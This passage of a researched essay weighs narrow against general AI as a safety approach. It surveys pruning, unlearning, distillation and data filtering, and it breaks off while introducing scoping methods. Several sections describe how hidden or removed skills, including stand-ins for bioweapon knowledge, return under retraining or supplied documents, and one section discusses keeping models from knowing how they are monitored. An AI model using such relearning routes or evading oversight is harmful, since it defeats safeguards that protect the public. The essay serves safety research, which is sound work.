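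Go shows that a clear specification is not enough. The rules define exactly what it means to win, but someone would still have to prove that the program plays soundly from every position. A Go board has 361 points, each black, white or empty, so there are up to 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172, too many for any computer to check one by one. A proof would have to cover huge numbers of positions at once, and that kind of proof is difficult to construct for a large neural network.

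The researchers who tried to repair Go programs had a more modest goal. They wanted a program that doesn't make mistakes people can easily correct, and that an adversary trained with little computation cannot reliably beat. These aims are sensible for an experiment, but they depend on what people find easy and how much computation an attacker uses, so a mathematician could not use them as specifications in a proof.

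Developers can sometimes put a small, conventional program between a neural network and the world, and verify that program instead of the network. Suppose a neural network recommends doses for an insulin pump. A few lines of code could reject any dose above a limit set by a doctor, and an engineer could prove that those lines always work. The patient might still get the wrong dose, but never one above the limit. This works well when a single number captures much of the danger. It is much harder for a general agent, whose harmful actions could take countless forms. LawZero's proposed safeguard for agents therefore relies on another AI model to estimate the chance of harm, and that model is harder to verify than the insulin limit.

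A specification also has to describe the right thing, which can be difficult even when the subject is narrow. The natural rule for a protein model is that each predicted shape must match the real one, but no proof about software can establish this, so researchers have to check the predictions by experiment. A rule against misuse would be harder still, because it would have to define which proteins are harmful, and the DNA-screening studies show that even specialists can't yet determine this reliably from a sequence alone.

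For these reasons, narrowness lowers the risk of losing control much more than the other two risks, as long as the model's subject doesn't teach it about people, computers or AI development. Narrowness makes failures easier to contain, but the Go programs show that it doesn't make them rare. It prevents misuse only when the subject itself is harmless. A government that allowed only narrow models would still have to screen DNA orders and decide who may use the most capable biological tools.

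## Can a model trained on one field match a general one?

Narrow systems can deliver most of the benefits of AI only if they do their jobs well enough. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark write in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that the most competent AI in any field today is a general system. The best models at mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis. Companies may just happen to build models this way, or breadth may help a model learn its speciality. Tegmark is one of the main advocates of tool AI, but his own experiment found that breadth can help a great deal.

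### Learning the simple parts first

The experiment used a puzzle about strings of ones and zeros. The parity of a group of digits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For the string 1011, task A is to find the parity of the first two digits, 1 and 0, so the answer is 1. Task B is to find the parity of the last two digits, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0. The combined task is to find the parity of all four digits, which include three ones, so the answer is 1. Someone who has already solved A and B can get the same result by taking the parity of those two answers.

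A few extra digits at the front of the string indicate whether the network should do A, B or both. The network isn't given the positions each task uses, so it has to learn them from examples with correct answers.

The real version had 64 digits and four simple tasks. Each simple task depended on four positions, so the combined task depended on 16. The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one, and 27 of them learned the combined task, typically within 200 million examples. They then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

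Parity is hard to learn because partial progress doesn't improve the score, so training has no small gains to follow. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still can't do better than a coin toss, since the last digit can always flip the answer. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that is also trained on the simple tasks can learn the four small parities first, which reduces the combined task to a parity of four digits.

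Networks with two internal layers learned the combined task faster than networks with one, and somewhat more often (27 of 40 against 19). This fits the explanation, because the first layer could solve the simple tasks and the second could combine them. But single-layer networks also did better when trained on the mixture than on the combined task alone, so some of the benefit must have another source.

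Michaud and his co-authors warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know how strong the effect is in real work. They point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad body of text. The extra tasks that helped were all parts of the combined task, so the experiment is not evidence that a protein model would benefit from training on Roman history. A developer who knew which simpler skills a field depends on could train a model on only those. But nobody has a complete list of those skills for medicine or programming, and a developer who trains on everything doesn't need one.

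Specialist language models also seem to benefit from broad training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that mixing a little specialist material into a model's initial broad training, before fine-tuning it on that subject, worked better than using more general text or a larger model. Jiang, Alber and colleagues (2025) describe a family of hospital models called Lang1 in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. Lang1 was trained on 80 billion tokens (short chunks of text) from medical records and 627 billion from the internet, so medical records made up only about 11% of its training data.

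Some language models are trained on a single field. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents Mini-Enedina, which was trained on 60,000 artificial examples of engineering calculations about shafts. But its developers did not compare it with a general model fine-tuned on the same examples, and no engineer assessed its answers. They say it is an open question whether training only on one field has any advantage.

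Most language models that companies sell as specialists are general models with extra training. Tests of these models can show whether specialisation improves performance, but not how well a model would do if it were narrow enough to be safe.

### Mathematics

Mathematics ought to suit specialist models because a computer can check the answers. Mathematicians write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software accepts it only if every step follows. Several teams have fine-tuned models, called provers, to write proofs in this form.

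*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) tested specialised provers and general models on 1,000 gaps that mathematicians had left in real Lean projects. With 32 attempts at each gap, the leading general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google filled between 13% and 21%. Two of the provers, Kimina and Goedel, filled about 8% and 11%. The provers did relatively better on competition problems, which their training had focused on. The test was somewhat unfair to them, because they had learned older versions of Lean and had practised proving whole theorems instead of filling gaps.

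Feedback made more difference than specialisation. Gemini Flash 3 filled 27.9% of the gaps when it could read Lean's error messages and try again up to 16 times, and 30.3% with a tool for searching Lean's library. Still, Lean's ordinary automatic commands, which involve no language model, filled some gaps that every model missed.

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) took this approach further. The team, mostly at Google, built software that has Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt a proof and then submits it to Lean. If the proof fails, Gemini splits the theorem into smaller claims and works on those, and the software stores each proven claim for reuse. This system solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Without the software, neither Gemini nor Goedel solved any of them in 128 attempts. LEAP also solved 70% of a set of 60 problems in the style of the International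 Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 48% for Aristotle, a system with specialised proving components, and 5% for Goedel.

One of the team's smaller tests suggests why the general model did so well. On the 30 easier olympiad problems, Gemini solved 20% with 128 independent attempts and 36.6% with a single attempt and up to 20 rounds of correction. Goedel's score fell from 10% to 6.6% with the same change. Reading an error message and revising a plan are general skills, and Goedel's training on proofs had apparently not given it enough of them.

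These results don't prove that specialisation itself is a handicap. Goedel has 32 billion parameters, or weights, and Gemini is probably much larger. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that Aleph Prover, a system built for proofs, had solved 668 of 672 past Putnam problems by January 2026, at an average cost of $68 each. But a system built for proofs may contain a general model. Kung and colleagues say that Aristotle and several similar systems use general models to plan a proof and specialised ones to write it in Lean.

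### Medicine

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. They compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two specialised products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. According to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider in realistic healthcare conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and the two products scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

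Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that both companies criticized the study. One problem is that the general models may have seen the answers to these public tests during training. The researchers therefore collected 100 questions based on doctors' real queries and asked physicians to rate the answers without knowing which system had written them. The physicians again rated the general models higher. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who was not involved, found this part among the most compelling, but added that general models have an advantage in such ratings because they write more fluently.

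OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, while Oermann said his team had followed the journal's disclosure rules. A later preprint put OpenEvidence ahead of the general models, but the company had helped develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians. Ghassemi says there is not enough evidence that any of these systems improves patients' health.

The study provides little evidence about narrow AI in the strict sense, because both specialised products are based on large language models, as TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes.

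A better test of medical training is to compare a medical model with the general model it came from. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two medical models improved on their originals by about 17% and 20%, but Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical fine-tuning, had the highest average score. *Medmarks* (2026) found that a newer general model overtook one medical model on one set of tests, 0.559 to 0.552, while the medical model kept its lead on open-ended questions. Medical training helps, but its benefit can be smaller than the gain from one generation of general models to the next. Specialists had a clearer lead in 2023, when *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* found that medical models with only 345 million parameters substantially outperformed much larger general models that had received only instructions and examples.

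Specialist models still do well with medical images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares MedGemma, Google's family of medical models, with the company's much larger general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives percentage scores for the 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma.

| Test | MedGemma | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
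|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the retina | 75.3 | 27.7 |
| Tissue samples | 71.6 | 42.7 |
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 49.9 | 37.0 |
| Skin conditions | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| Licensing exam questions | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Harder exam questions | 25.7 | 43.1 |

MedGemma had trained on images from the same collections as the retina and tissue tests, which helps explain its large lead there. The X-ray result is more convincing because none of MedGemma's training images came from the source of that test's images. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also no longer Google's best model, so a newer one might close some of the gap. And MedGemma is not narrow, since Google built it from a general model, Gemma 3, and deliberately preserved its general abilities.

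### Proteins, weather, coding and finance

General models are starting to take on protein problems, which are AlphaFold's field. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large science model with a biology specialist trained on the same underlying data. The general model scored 78.14 to the specialist's 2.57 on a test about fluorescent proteins, and 72.70 to 19.79 on a test of enzyme function. The paper credits the larger model's size and stronger general reasoning. However, the model's developers ran the comparison themselves, and a specialist that scores 2.57 is a weak baseline. The result doesn't show that Intern-S1-Pro could replace AlphaFold.

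Weather forecasting is a clearer success for narrow AI. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model on about four decades of weather records and reported in 2023 that it beat the leading conventional forecasting system on most measures. A chatbot could explain a forecast, but it would do better to get the numbers from a system like this.

The leading coding systems run on general models, even though a program's tests provide a clear score. Michaud and colleagues note that coding assistants carry much knowledge their users never need. Some of that breadth is probably useful, because a programmer has to understand what a customer wants and what the software is for.

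In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, on a roughly equal mixture of financial and general text. Within months, other researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, did better on several tests of financial language.

General models also did better than science specialists in a broad test of scientific reasoning about real experiments. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four specialists averaged 25.0%. But the models differed in size and training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of specialisation alone.

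### Where specialists still lead

Oermann, whose team found that general chatbots outperformed clinical products, also co-wrote the Lang1 paper, which argues that general models aren't good enough for running a hospital. The two findings are compatible because the tasks are so different. A licensing exam tests medical knowledge that is widely available in text, while predicting how long a patient will stay depends partly on how a particular hospital works.

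In *MedJev* (2026), a language model with no training on the specific tasks predicted very well which patients would die in hospital, scoring 0.926 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a simple statistical method that used weighted word counts and had learned from past cases beat it by 0.045 at predicting whether a patient would stay more than seven days.

*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* found a similar result for sorting patients' online requests. A model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on one hospital's data, beat a general chat model and a medical one. The authors acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, since the chat models had not been trained on the hospital's data. But it is realistic, because a hospital can choose to train a small model on its own records.

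Specialist models tend to lead when the important information isn't in public text, as with scans, weather measurements and hospital records. These tasks also usually have a fixed question and a recorded answer, so developers can measure progress. Education often lacks such an answer. *ELBench* (2026) found that two education models did not lead either of its education tests, and it notes that there is no agreed right response for tasks that call for high-level teaching judgement. A clear score is not enough to give specialists the lead, however. In mathematics, general models can use the same proof checker as specialists.

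Specialists don't always need to be large, either. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) tested models on four tasks involving images of the eye. RETFound, a specialist with 303 million parameters, was better only at the hardest task, grading diabetic eye disease. On the other three, models about a tenth of its size, first trained on everyday photographs, did as well or better. A hospital could use one of these small models without giving it the ability to converse or write software.

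### What people would give up

Aguirre claims in *Keep the Future Human* that tool AI can provide almost everything humanity wants. He argues that we don't need an AI nuclear physicist, because we already have human ones who would benefit from better tools. Scientists would supply the broad understanding, and narrow systems would do the specialised work. He also proposes combining several limited systems, with people monitoring how they work together.

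His claim is easier to defend than the claim that narrow systems could provide almost everything, because his tool AI would still include something like today's chatbots. If a government allowed only narrow models, as Yampolskiy's position suggests, people would also lose general assistants for writing, research and programming.

How much restricting general models would hold back science depends on what those models can add, and some of the most reliable evidence comes from mathematics. LEAP produced complete proofs for nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, without web access or existing proofs to copy, and Lean verified them. Another AI system, AlphaProof Nexus, had already solved all nine. LEAP's developers chose the problems for that reason, so the result doesn't show how often LEAP would succeed on unsolved problems.

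LEAP also worked on part of a problem posed by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Other people supplied a written argument of roughly 20 pages, and LEAP turned it into more than 5,000 lines of verified Lean. This is valuable because checking a long proof can take experts years, but LEAP did not have to find the argument itself.

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, though people still have to make sure the formal statement matches the original problem. Results outside mathematics usually have no such check. Intern-S1-Pro's protein scores come from its own developers, who did not report laboratory tests alongside the comparison. General models led the test of reasoning about experiments, but on average they got more than 60% of the questions wrong.

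On this evidence, Aguirre is probably right that a limit on more powerful general systems would mean losing fairly little at first, at least in fields such as protein structure and weather. The loss would be greater in work that moves between subjects or requires constant revision. LEAP's 12 Putnam proofs took 822 minutes in total, and would have taken far longer if a mathematician had had to approve every failed attempt and choose the next step. The loss would also grow over time if general models would otherwise have kept improving.

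### One general model or many small ones

A company that builds a general model pays for its broad training once and can then sell it to hospitals, banks and software firms. If it builds specialist models instead, it has to find data, train a model and test it for each field, and it risks the next general model doing the job better. This gives companies a strong commercial reason to build general models, apart from any demand for agents.

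Specialist models are often cheaper to use. A small model needs less computing power for each answer, and a hospital may be able to run it on its own machines. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that general models consistently outperformed medical ones, but that medical models did well for their size. It also notes that local models are useful where patients' data must stay on site. For a task repeated millions of times, such as sorting messages, a small specialist model may be the better choice even if a general one is slightly more accurate.

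An older essay, *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, predicted that 1,000 narrow networks would outperform one AGI if both sides had the same data and computing power. The comparisons in mathematics and medicine don't settle whether this is true, because the general models were usually much larger. But they do show a weakness in the prediction. If many specialists need the same broad training before they can learn their own fields, then building 1,000 separate networks would mean repeating that training 1,000 times.

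If the law limited general models, developers of specialized models would no longer have to worry about a more powerful general model overtaking theirs, so they could invest more in each field and expect the investment to last. However, many of them build on someone else's general model, and those models would stop improving at the limit. This would affect medical chatbots more than weather models, which are trained on their own data.

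## Can a general model be cut down to a narrow one?

If broad training helps a model learn its speciality, a developer could train a general model first and narrow it afterwards. Researchers have tried this by deleting parts of the network, retraining it to forget, and training a new network to imitate only the behaviour they want. They have also left whole subjects out of the training data, so there is less to remove later.

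To show that any of these methods makes a model safer, a developer has to test the skills the model was supposed to lose as well as those it was supposed to keep. The developer should also train the model on some material about the lost subject and see how fast the skill comes back. If it comes back much faster than a model never trained on the subject could learn it, the skill was still in the weights. This retraining test matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. It is also useful for models that a company keeps to itself, because if retraining can't easily revive a skill, a clever prompt probably can't bring it out either.

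### Pruning

Pruning usually means deleting neurons, the small units that combine a network's inputs using its weights. Michaud and colleagues, whose parity puzzle showed how broad training can help, also tried to prune general networks into narrow ones. They gave each neuron a score by deleting it temporarily and measuring the change in the network's loss, a measure of its errors, on the field they wanted to keep:

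score of a neuron = | average loss without the neuron − average loss with it |

The researchers scored each neuron by how much the model's loss rose when they deleted it. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00 on Python code. If deleting a neuron raises the loss to 2.01, that neuron scores 0.01. One whose deletion raises the loss to 2.30 scores 0.30 and is worth keeping. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first until the network was as small as they wanted. Language models have too many neurons to test one at a time, so the researchers estimated their scores from the rate at which the loss changes with the weights. The estimates agreed only moderately with the true scores.

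They first tried pruning a small network that had learned six simple parity tasks and two combined ones, aiming to keep one combined task and remove the other. Pruning alone soon damaged the task they wanted to keep. A little retraining repaired it, but could often restore part of the unwanted task too, because the two tasks shared neurons. How much the tasks overlapped varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

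The researchers got a better result by preparing the network before they pruned it. They trained it further on the wanted task while minimising

loss on the wanted task + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the neurons' weights),

where the size of a neuron's weights is the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ sets how heavily size counts. This pushes the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. The researchers could then prune the network more heavily, and they couldn't recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning. This is a real success at narrowing, but on a network that knew only eight artificial tasks.

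They then started with a network that recognised all ten handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy and tried to make a small one that recognised only the even digits with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning needed less data for a given size than training a small network from scratch or by distillation, which means training it to imitate the large one. Pruning could also reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons in the network's internal layers, which the other methods couldn't do consistently.

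The last test used Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, and aimed to preserve its performance on Python code. That performance fell quickly as the researchers deleted neurons, but a little further training on Python restored it, even when they had removed 80% of the neurons in the layers they pruned. For a given model size and amount of data, pruning followed by further training again worked better than training from scratch or by distillation, though the researchers call this finding tentative.

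Neither the digit test nor the Llama test measured performance outside the field the researchers wanted to keep. They acknowledge this limitation, which is a serious one for safety. A model missing most of those neurons has probably lost some abilities, but nobody knows which. It might have lost all its knowledge of chemistry or very little of it. The results show that pruning is an efficient way to make a small Python model, but they don't show that the model can do only Python.

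### Where skills sit in a network

In another test on Llama, Michaud and colleagues deleted parts of the network at random. After moderate retraining on Python, the randomly pruned models did about as well as the carefully pruned ones.

If the model's Python skill depended on a particular group of neurons, random deletion should have destroyed many of them and slowed the model's recovery. The result suggests that the skill is spread across much of the network and that most neurons contribute to many skills. The researchers acknowledge that a better scoring method might reveal a division that theirs missed.

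Earlier work seems to point the other way. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, scored neurons by comparing their activity on two kinds of text:

score = average activity on text to forget ÷ average activity on text to keep

They deleted the highest-scoring 2% of neurons, recalculated the scores and repeated. When they removed coding ability from a model with 6.7 billion parameters, its accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when its accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. Reducing accuracy on code by 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. Some neurons therefore matter more for code than for other text, but the model's coding and general abilities are far from fully separate.

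How well the method worked also depended on how similar the skills were. In image models, the researchers could separate recognising birds from recognising other things fairly well. In language models, they found it harder to separate Python from other programming than programming from general text. This is discouraging for safety, because dangerous knowledge is usually closely related to useful knowledge. For example, a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of how to design pathogens will want to keep its knowledge of vaccines.

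The two findings are compatible because Pochinkov and Schoots measured models straight after pruning, while Michaud and his co-authors compared models after retraining. Removing carefully chosen neurons can disable a skill at once, but retraining can make up for the loss of almost any set of neurons. Retraining therefore helps a developer who wants to preserve a model's Python skills, but it might just as easily revive a skill that a developer wants to remove for good. Michaud and his co-authors did not check whether it revived unwanted skills in Llama.

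A more basic question is what a general model has learned. If it has learned many separate skills, a developer should in principle be able to copy one of them into a smaller model. If its abilities come from a single general method of reasoning, a narrow version as strong as the original might be impossible. The random-pruning result doesn't settle which is true, since separate skills could still be spread over the same neurons.

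### Unlearning

Unlearning leaves the network whole and changes its weights so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge. One approach runs training in reverse. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, so the developer instead raises the loss on the material to forget, while continuing to train normally on other material to protect the rest:

minimise (loss on material to keep) − (loss on material to forget)

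Another approach scrambles the model's internal activity whenever the forbidden subject comes up.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviews these methods and concludes that they typically mask abilities without eliminating them. A small amount of further training can bring the knowledge back, sometimes even when the new training data are harmless and unrelated to it. The paper also cites an analysis of the scrambling approach, which found that the knowledge was still there and that much of the effect came from noise the altered model added when it detected the subject.

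In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show the difference between hiding a skill and deleting it. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean and tried to remove the Korean. For comparison, they trained a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical.

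When the researchers trained both models on Korean again, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, even though its answers had suggested that it had forgotten the language. The same thing happened when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction.

This probably happens because training stops changing a network once its outputs are right. A small adjustment can suppress the Korean while leaving most of what produced it in place. An inspector who could only question the two models therefore could not tell them apart, so a law requiring developers to remove a skill would need a test that involves retraining.

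Barez and his co-authors also argue that even if unlearning did delete its target, a model could rebuild the missing ability from what it still knows. For example, it could work out how to attack a computer system by combining basic programming concepts. An ability often draws on knowledge from several fields, most of it harmless, whereas a fact such as the name of a virus may come from a few documents. They make this argument in a review of other work, without a new experiment to support it. If they are right, the problem should get worse as models become better at reasoning, so unlearning would be least reliable in the most capable models.

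Their review also casts doubt on using unlearning to make a general model narrow. Each round of unlearning tends to damage some of the abilities the developer wanted to keep, and the next round starts from the damaged model. If a developer removed medicine, then law, then history and so on, the damage would accumulate, and the model might end up performing poorly at its remaining speciality.

### Distillation into a fresh network

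In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Lee and colleagues found that this can largely remove a skill that unlearning has only hidden. They used unlearning to suppress a model's Korean, then made that model the teacher for a student with random starting weights. The student learned only from the teacher's outputs, which contained little Korean, and had no access to the teacher's weights, where the skill survived.

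Students made in this way relearned the removed skills much more slowly than their teachers. In some cases they were about as slow as a model that had never trained on the material. The result depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In the arithmetic test, the best unlearning method left a teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The scrambling method left its teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and the student made from that teacher relearned the removed skills faster.

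The drawback is that training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation. To reduce the cost, the researchers damaged the unlearned model instead of starting with a blank one, and used distillation to repair it. They calculated the damaged weights as

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and a higher α destroys more of it. For example, if α is 0.6, β is 0.1, the old weight is 0.50 and the random number is 0.20, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. More damage made the skill harder to relearn, but the model also took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60% to 80% as much computation to produce. The researchers also had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas developers who filter must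 check all of it.

Those results come from small models and simple skills. The researchers also tried the method on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, using questions about biology and hacking that stand in for dangerous knowledge. It again slowed relearning, but the model's average score on a broad test of general knowledge was 4.88% lower. Other unlearning methods balanced safety and general ability about as well. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as its original training. A company with more data and computing power could test this.

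A developer could also make a narrow model by distillation, having a general teacher demonstrate only Python and training a blank student on the demonstrations. Michaud and his co-authors did roughly this with Llama, and pruning gave better results for the same amount of data. Pruning is efficient because it reuses the old weights, but Lee's experiments suggest that hidden skills survive in those weights. Pruning may therefore be one of the least secure ways to make a specialist.

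### Filtering the training data

A developer who leaves a subject out of the training data doesn't have to remove it from the model afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by trying to train language models with 6.9 billion parameters that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but were otherwise normal.

The researchers used another language model to compile a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Software then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of the keywords. The strictest version of the filter removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

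The team measured the result with multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology. A model could score 46% on the standard set just by picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear decline.

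The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing material over 10,000 steps. According to their survey of earlier work, several hundred steps or fewer had consistently been enough to undo other safeguards. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as the models the team had protected by unlearning. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles soon undid the unlearning, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subject.

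This protection is strong compared with the alternatives but limited in absolute terms. The original models had trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers' attempt to restore the knowledge used about 1/1,800 of that number and took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and his co-authors accept that anyone able to run such training for a short time could run it for longer. They think finding good material would be harder, because the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder still to assemble. But they say nobody yet understands how the effort spent on the data relates to the success of the retraining.

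### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Filtering whole documents is wasteful. If an article about farming contains one sentence about a disease, the developer has to either keep the sentence or throw away the article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the model could read the filtered tokens but did not learn to predict them. A stricter version replaced them with a blank marker.

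The researchers tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous abilities because they could afford to train only fairly small models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which are too weak to show such abilities. They report that the stricter version of their method slowed the largest model's learning on medical text more than 7,000-fold.

To calculate this figure, they measured the filtered model's loss on medical text and worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A filtered model trained for 7,000 hours would match the loss of an unfiltered model trained for only one hour on the same machine. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold, so a model filtered this way and trained for 7,000 hours would match an unfiltered one trained for about 233 hours. The slowdown was greater in larger models.

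The 7,000-fold figure does not measure the work needed to restore the medical knowledge, because someone who retrains the model starts with a network that has already learned English and biology and has to add only the missing part. Rathi and Radford measured this separately by counting the tokens of medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. The largest models needed about 13 times as many tokens after the stricter version of token filtering as after an unlearning method, 3 times as many after the milder version, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. As models got larger, restoring the knowledge took a smaller share of their original training computation, but filtering's advantage over unlearning grew.

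Loss on medical text is also an indirect measure of ability, so the researchers gave their largest models medical exam questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two of the exams. Their written answers were often nonsense, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on their scores in subjects less related to medicine.

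The method depends on accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the researchers' reference labels for about 11% of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made the filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks remotely medical, but that makes the model worse at other things too.

It is also unclear how well these results carry over to the largest models. Each of O'Brien's models took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Aguirre's figure for the leading models of early 2025 is at least 400 times larger. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses. They also say that most leading developers already do some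 basic filtering. But O'Brien and his co-authors report that developers who had mentioned such filtering by 2025 had not said precisely what they removed or how they checked that it worked.

### Material supplied at the time of use

A model that has never learned a subject can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question.

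Unlearning did better here, because this particular method also disrupts the model's handling of the subject when someone supplies the text. A model with both protections therefore resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one. But none of the models resisted retraining combined with supplied text.

The researchers point out that someone who can find the right document could simply read it, so the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for a single document but less convincing for an agent that can search thousands of papers, compare them and explain the results to a beginner.

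A general model with a gap in its knowledge can still read and reason, so the gap lasts only until the model gets the missing information. If it has access to the web, that may not take long. A model that handles only protein sequences is narrow from the start, and giving it a virology paper achieves nothing because it can't read.

O'Brien and his co-authors think this could benefit companies that keep their models' weights private. Such a company could train a model without the sensitive material and connect it to a library of that material only for trusted users.

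### Skills that harmful and useful work share

Filtering and unlearning both need someone to say what the model should not know, which is hard when the same knowledge serves good and bad purposes. A programmer who wants to avoid security flaws needs to understand them, and so does a criminal who wants to exploit them. Removing this knowledge could make the model less safe in ordinary use because, as Barez and colleagues warn, it might then fail to notice flaws in new code.

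Rathi and Radford call filtering a blunt instrument because their classifier flags text *about* a subject, which isn't always the text that teaches a dangerous skill. They suggest that a company could release a filtered model to the public and offer a fully capable one to approved users. Their results indicate that the company could make the capable model by training the filtered one further on the removed material, without repeating the whole training.

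Some unwanted behaviour isn't tied to a subject. O'Brien and his co-authors compared their results with other researchers' attempts to make models safer by filtering out abusive and harmful text. Those models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents, but not for general tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests.

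If they are right, these methods are better suited to preventing misuse than to preventing loss of control. A developer can list words that appear in texts about pathogens, but there is no such list for deception, persuasion or long-term planning, which people describe in novels, news reports, business advice and history books. Removing all of that would leave very little to train a general model on.

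Developers might still be able to remove some of the specific knowledge that would help a model evade oversight. Rathi and Radford propose filtering out material about how researchers test and monitor AI systems, and Barez and his co-authors suggest using unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of its own situation. Both ideas are worth testing, but neither paper reports an experiment on its own proposal.

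### A strong model that can do only one thing

None of these experiments turned a general model into a narrow one. The attempts to remove a single subject would have left a general model even if they had fully succeeded. Michaud and his co-authors tried to keep one field and discard the rest, by pruning and by distillation. But the network with eight artificial tasks was the only one in which they checked whether an unwanted skill was gone, and there pruning had removed it.

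Pochinkov and Schoots removed coding ability from language models, then tried the reverse, keeping coding and removing general text ability. In the reverse test, accuracy fell more on general text than on code, but it fell on both, so the models became narrower but also worse at coding.

Researchers could now run a more direct test by pruning a capable model down to Python and then questioning it on medicine, law, chemistry and many other subjects. They could also train it a little on each subject and compare how fast it learns with how fast a blank network of the same size does. If the two learned at the same speed, that would be good evidence that the pruned model had really lost those subjects. It would probably still keep a fair amount of English, since programmers use English in comments and function names.

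## Can a general model be held to one job?

Nobody has yet cut a capable general model down to a narrow one, so companies that want a specialist usually rely on scoping, which leaves the model's other abilities in place. How much scoping improves safety depends on how reliably the model refuses requests outside its job and whether it keeps to that job when it works as an agent.

### Ways of scoping a model

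The simplest way to hold a general model to one job is to write instructions, known as a system prompt, that the model receives before the user's messages. A bank might tell the model to answer questions about accounts and refuse everything else. This costs almost nothing, and the bank can change the instructions in minutes.

A developer can also fine-tune the model on examples that pair permitted requests with good answers and all other requests with refusals. A variant called preference training trains the model to favour the better of two responses to each request.

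Other methods use the model's internal activity, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a request. A probe is a small separate network that reads this activity and decides whether to let the request through. A method called circuit breakers changes the model itself. It trains the model to minimise a weighted sum of two quantities:

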